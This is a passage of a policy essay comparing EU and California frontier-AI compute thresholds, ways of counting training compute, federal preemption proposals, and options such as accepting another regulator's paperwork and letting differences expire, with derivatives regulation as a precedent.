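Cimino defended preemption in a statement reproduced by thezvi. He compared it to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and argued that common standards make sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws on whistleblowers and child protection, and people could still sue under state common law. He also said some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that didn't limit other regulation, so a federal safety law might need some preemption to succeed. Anthropic has since promised to clarify that states keep a role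 in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models.

The company's own framework provides a good test for the final bill. Under it, Congress should override state law only if the federal rules meet or exceed the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions those rules cover. Saving paperwork would therefore not be enough to justify preemption, and Congress would first have to show that the federal duties are at least as protective as the state duties they replace.

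If an equivalent federal law replaced the state laws, the yearly cost for a developer covered by all five regimes would fall only from $15 million to $13 million. The developer would still face three regimes, because Congress can't override the laws of the EU or South Korea.

Congress might also be able to get much of that saving without preempting state laws. All three state laws already let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A federal law with strong enough standards could therefore replace some of the state paperwork while leaving the state laws in force.

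## Can countries keep different thresholds at a lower cost?

Governments can keep different thresholds and still reduce duplicated work and the danger to each other. They could count compute the same way, agree on a maximum threshold, accept each other's paperwork, or let a difference expire unless a published evaluation supports it. They could combine these arrangements, but the common count has to come first, because without it two governments could set the same number and still cover different models.

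Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, by the EU's count, and sells it in Germany and California. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, then evaluate it and reduce any systemic risks. California requires nothing of the company. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the state encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models, but this company is a frontier developer only if it has also trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP.

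### One way of counting

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers how to count training compute. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and leave out. SB 53 covers how to count compute in one sentence.

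| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning | Doesn't count | Unclear; may be part of "reinforcement learning" |
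| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Merging existing models | Training of all the merged models counts | Unclear; may be a "material modification" |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | None stated |

The rule on discarded data can add a lot to the compute total, because a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100.

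Suppose the company in the example used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run, 1.2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 0.8 × 10^25 for private synthetic data. Its EU total is 5 × 10^25, and its California total is 4.2 × 10^25 if SB 53 leaves out synthetic data. Both totals are in the middle band, so the difference has no effect. But a smaller model with the same proportions and an EU total of 1.1 × 10^25 would have a California total of about 9.2 × 10^24. The EU would cover this model, but California would not, even if it lowered its threshold to 10^25.

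Companies that fine-tune someone else's model create a bigger discrepancy. Lawfare asks whether a developer that starts from an openly available model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, must count the compute used to train the original. SB 53's wording seems to require this, although the original developer may never have disclosed the figure. Under that reading, a startup that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have a frontier model, at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, after using only 2% of the compute itself.

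The startup could reply that SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A court might have to decide who is right. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the startup wouldn't become the model's provider, because it used far less than a third of the original compute. A company that uses more than a third has to document only its own changes and new training data.

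The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model, even after release. If the company in the example used another 10^25 FLOP for each update, the sixth update would take its model past 10^26. SB 53 also adds up the compute a developer uses for modifications, so California would probably cover the model from then on. Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

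Governments could solve most of these problems with an itemised count. Developers would record each kind of computation separately, using shared definitions, and each government would add up the items its law counts and compare the total with its threshold. From the same company record, the Commission would get 5 × 10^25 and California would get 4.2 × 10^25. The company would keep one set of records, and researchers could compare results from the two places without guessing which models each law covered. California could also count something the EU leaves out, so developers couldn't exploit the same gap everywhere.

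Countries could adopt the itemised count without a treaty. SB 53 already directs California's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. CalMatters reports that Newsom's experts want state standards to refer to national and international ones. Some people have also worked on AI policy in both California and the EU. According to CSIS, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice and co-wrote California's expert report.

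Keeping the shared definitions up to date would be harder. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. The Commission can amend its guidelines as experience requires, but California's legislature would have to change SB 53. If only one side revised its list, the two would differ again. California could avoid this by having SB 53 refer to a standard that an outside body maintains, but it would then give up some control over whom the law covers.

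### A minimum that countries may exceed

Governments could agree on a minimum level of protection and let any of them go further. For compute thresholds, this means agreeing on the highest threshold anyone may set. If that maximum were 10^26, the EU could keep its threshold at 10^25, but California couldn't raise its threshold to 10^27 to please its developers. The company would still have duties for its model only in the EU. If the maximum were 10^25, California would have to cover the model too, while the EU could lower its threshold to 10^24.

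This arrangement accommodates cautious populations and limits the harm a lenient government can do to its neighbours. But it doesn't save developers any paperwork, and it rules out experiments with higher thresholds.

Congress is considering something similar for the states. The FRONTIER Act, which has a threshold of 10^26, would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised version. Its "floor preemption" would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

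The revision would matter for the company's model. Under the July wording, a California law extending SB 53's duties to the middle band would probably have counted as a new obligation, so the federal law would have overridden it. The revised version would probably let California lower its threshold to 10^25.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. A state law might cover models above 10^25 and allow 15 days for incident reports, while a federal law covers models above 10^26 and allows 72 hours. The state law would cover more models, but the federal law would get reports to officials sooner. Congress could avoid this problem by comparing the laws one duty at a time. The state's lower threshold would stand, and developers of models above 10^26 would have to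 meet the federal deadline.

A minimum also won't satisfy anyone who wants one set of rules. In July, the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's co-sponsor, promoted the bill as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork. The bill can't guarantee uniformity if states may exceed the federal rules.

### Accepting another regulator's paperwork

Under substituted compliance, each government keeps its own law but lets a developer meet a duty under it by meeting an equivalent duty elsewhere. California's SB 53 already allows this for incident reports, once the state's Office of Emergency Services designates federal rules as equivalent. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rules, and California treats it as complying with the state's. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal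 rules stop being equivalent.

State and federal rules could stop being equivalent even if federal law stayed the same. Suppose Congress adopted the 15-day deadline in Anthropic's framework, which matches California's current one. If California then shortened its deadline to 48 hours, as Newsom's experts recommend, developers would have to start filing separately again.

California and New York accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting, while Illinois also accepts them for safety frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster. A filing with the EU doesn't qualify, because these provisions concern federal rules. But California's SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card (a public description of a model and its tests), which the developer could write to satisfy several governments.

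While thresholds differ, substituted compliance helps only developers above the higher one. The company in the example gains nothing from it today, because California imposes no duty on it that could be waived. But substituted compliance would make it much cheaper to comply with a lower threshold in California. If the state moved to 10^25 and accepted EU evaluations, the company could submit the file it had already prepared for the EU. Only developers that keep their models out of Europe would have to prepare evaluations from scratch.

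California would give up an independent examination in exchange for this saving. If the EU's evaluators missed a danger, California would be relying on the same mistaken evaluation. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first and may set out a common approach for them. California could accept most files but test a few models itself to check whether the European evaluations are reliable.

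### What happened with derivatives

Financial regulators have used substituted compliance for more than a decade for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 crisis, the United States and the EU each wrote new rules for derivatives dealers, and a French bank that traded with an American one could fall under both sets of rules.

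In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most of the American swaps market, began to let foreign dealers meet some of its requirements by following comparable rules at home. The foreign rules had to achieve the same aims but didn't need identical wording. That December the CFTC accepted parts of the rules in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland.

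Agreement on clearing houses took longer. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and absorb the loss if one side can't pay, so they collect collateral in advance. The CFTC and the European Commission disagreed about how much collateral clearing houses should collect, and announced a settlement only in February 2016, after about three years of talks. Congress passed the underlying law in 2010, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates a smaller part of the American market, didn't accept any foreign country's rules until December 2020, when it accepted Germany's.

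Governments can also withhold recognition for political reasons. In June 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse while pressing Switzerland to accept a wider agreement on their relations.

AI regulators would have an advantage over the CFTC because they would deal with a few dozen models instead of a huge volume of trades, so officials could read each file. But the financial regulators were carrying out reforms that the G20 governments had already agreed on in 2009, and they could compare detailed rules on collateral and record-keeping. The EU and California have no similar agreement about AI, and nobody yet knows what a good evaluation of a frontier model has to include. The two should probably start with incident reports, which are easier to compare than evaluations.

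### Differences that expire

A government could also adopt a different threshold for a fixed period. An agency would publish an evaluation before the period ended, and the different threshold would expire unless lawmakers renewed it. The government could still learn from its own threshold without keeping an unjustified difference indefinitely.

How long the period should last depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. Suppose 15 models a year enter the middle band, as Kumar and Manning's forecast implies, and the EU's evaluators don't find a particular dangerous ability in any of them. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months.

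| Length of the period | Models evaluated | Share that could still have the ability (95% confidence) | Compute needed at the end to match a 10^26 model from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | Up to 18% | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 30 | Up to 10% | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 45 | Up to 6% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 years | 75 | Up to 4% | 7.4 × 10^24 |

A longer period gives officials better evidence, but about models that are increasingly out of date. After five years, developers could match the older 10^26 model using less compute than even the EU's threshold. Two years seems a reasonable compromise, with an earlier review if evaluators find the ability in even one model.

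Congress has had a related debate about time limits on preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would override state laws for three years. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that its preemption clause had no expiry date. He also pointed out that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relies on would take years to set up. When preemption starts can therefore matter as much as when it ends, and Congress could leave the state laws in force until the auditors were ready.

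Some state lawmakers think even three years is too long. In December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, was still criticizing a three-year provision, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Lawmakers also have to choose what happens if they do nothing. A US law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it, and the protection didn't return until November. If a compute threshold expired the same way, developers would have no duties until lawmakers agreed on a replacement. It would be safer for the higher threshold to fall automatically to the lower one.

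Suppose California kept its threshold at 10^26 until January 2029, when it would drop to 10^25 unless the legislature voted to renew. If the Commission's evaluators had found that the company's model could carry out a major cyberattack without help, California's evaluation would have to include this finding, and lawmakers would struggle to defend a renewal. The threshold would drop, and the company would send California its EU file. If all 30 models evaluated in the meantime had passed, lawmakers would have a decent case for keeping 10^26 for another two years.

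Deadlines don't guarantee a serious review, though. After Brexit, the EU temporarily allowed London's clearing houses to serve European banks, then extended the permission to 2025 and again to 2028 because the banks still depended on them. The Commission's power to change the EU's compute threshold lasts five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A published evaluation at least makes it harder for lawmakers to renew a difference in thresholds without giving a reason.

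### Is fragmentation here to stay?

Some writers think governments should stop trying to make their AI rules fit together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* presents 2025 as the year hopes for global coherence gave way to incompatible national rules. It argues that summits are unlikely to produce global governance soon, and that the important decisions will come from the banks, hospitals, laboratories and city governments that use AI.

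The essay is explicitly about AI adoption, not AI infrastructure, so it supports different compute thresholds only indirectly. A hospital in Ohio and a bank in Frankfurt need different rules because they use AI for different things. But they may buy the same model, and a compute threshold applies to it before either has decided how to use it.

*The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments make their rules compatible without making them uniform. It suggests writing international standards into national laws, producing "crosswalks" that match one framework's requirements to another's, and adding AI provisions to trade agreements. An itemised compute count would be a small crosswalk. The paper cites an estimate from APEC, a group of Pacific economies, that compatible rules could increase cross-border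 AI services by 11% to 44% a year. The estimate covers AI rules in general, so it doesn't show what different compute thresholds cost.

In the same dispute inside the United States, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, so most of the supposed saving probably has nothing to do with frontier models.

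Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, gave a better argument for common rules at a panel on 1 December. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, Keith reports. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the strictest rule. Different compute thresholds don't create such conflicts.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Fiefia defended the states as "laboratories of democracy", but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Compute thresholds mainly address those risks, so even his defence of state experiments doesn't extend to different thresholds in California and Utah.

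Still, the states won't easily give up their own thresholds. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress has even less power over the EU's threshold. Some differences will therefore remain for years, whatever their merits. In the meantime, California and the EU could agree on how to count compute, because neither would have to change its threshold.
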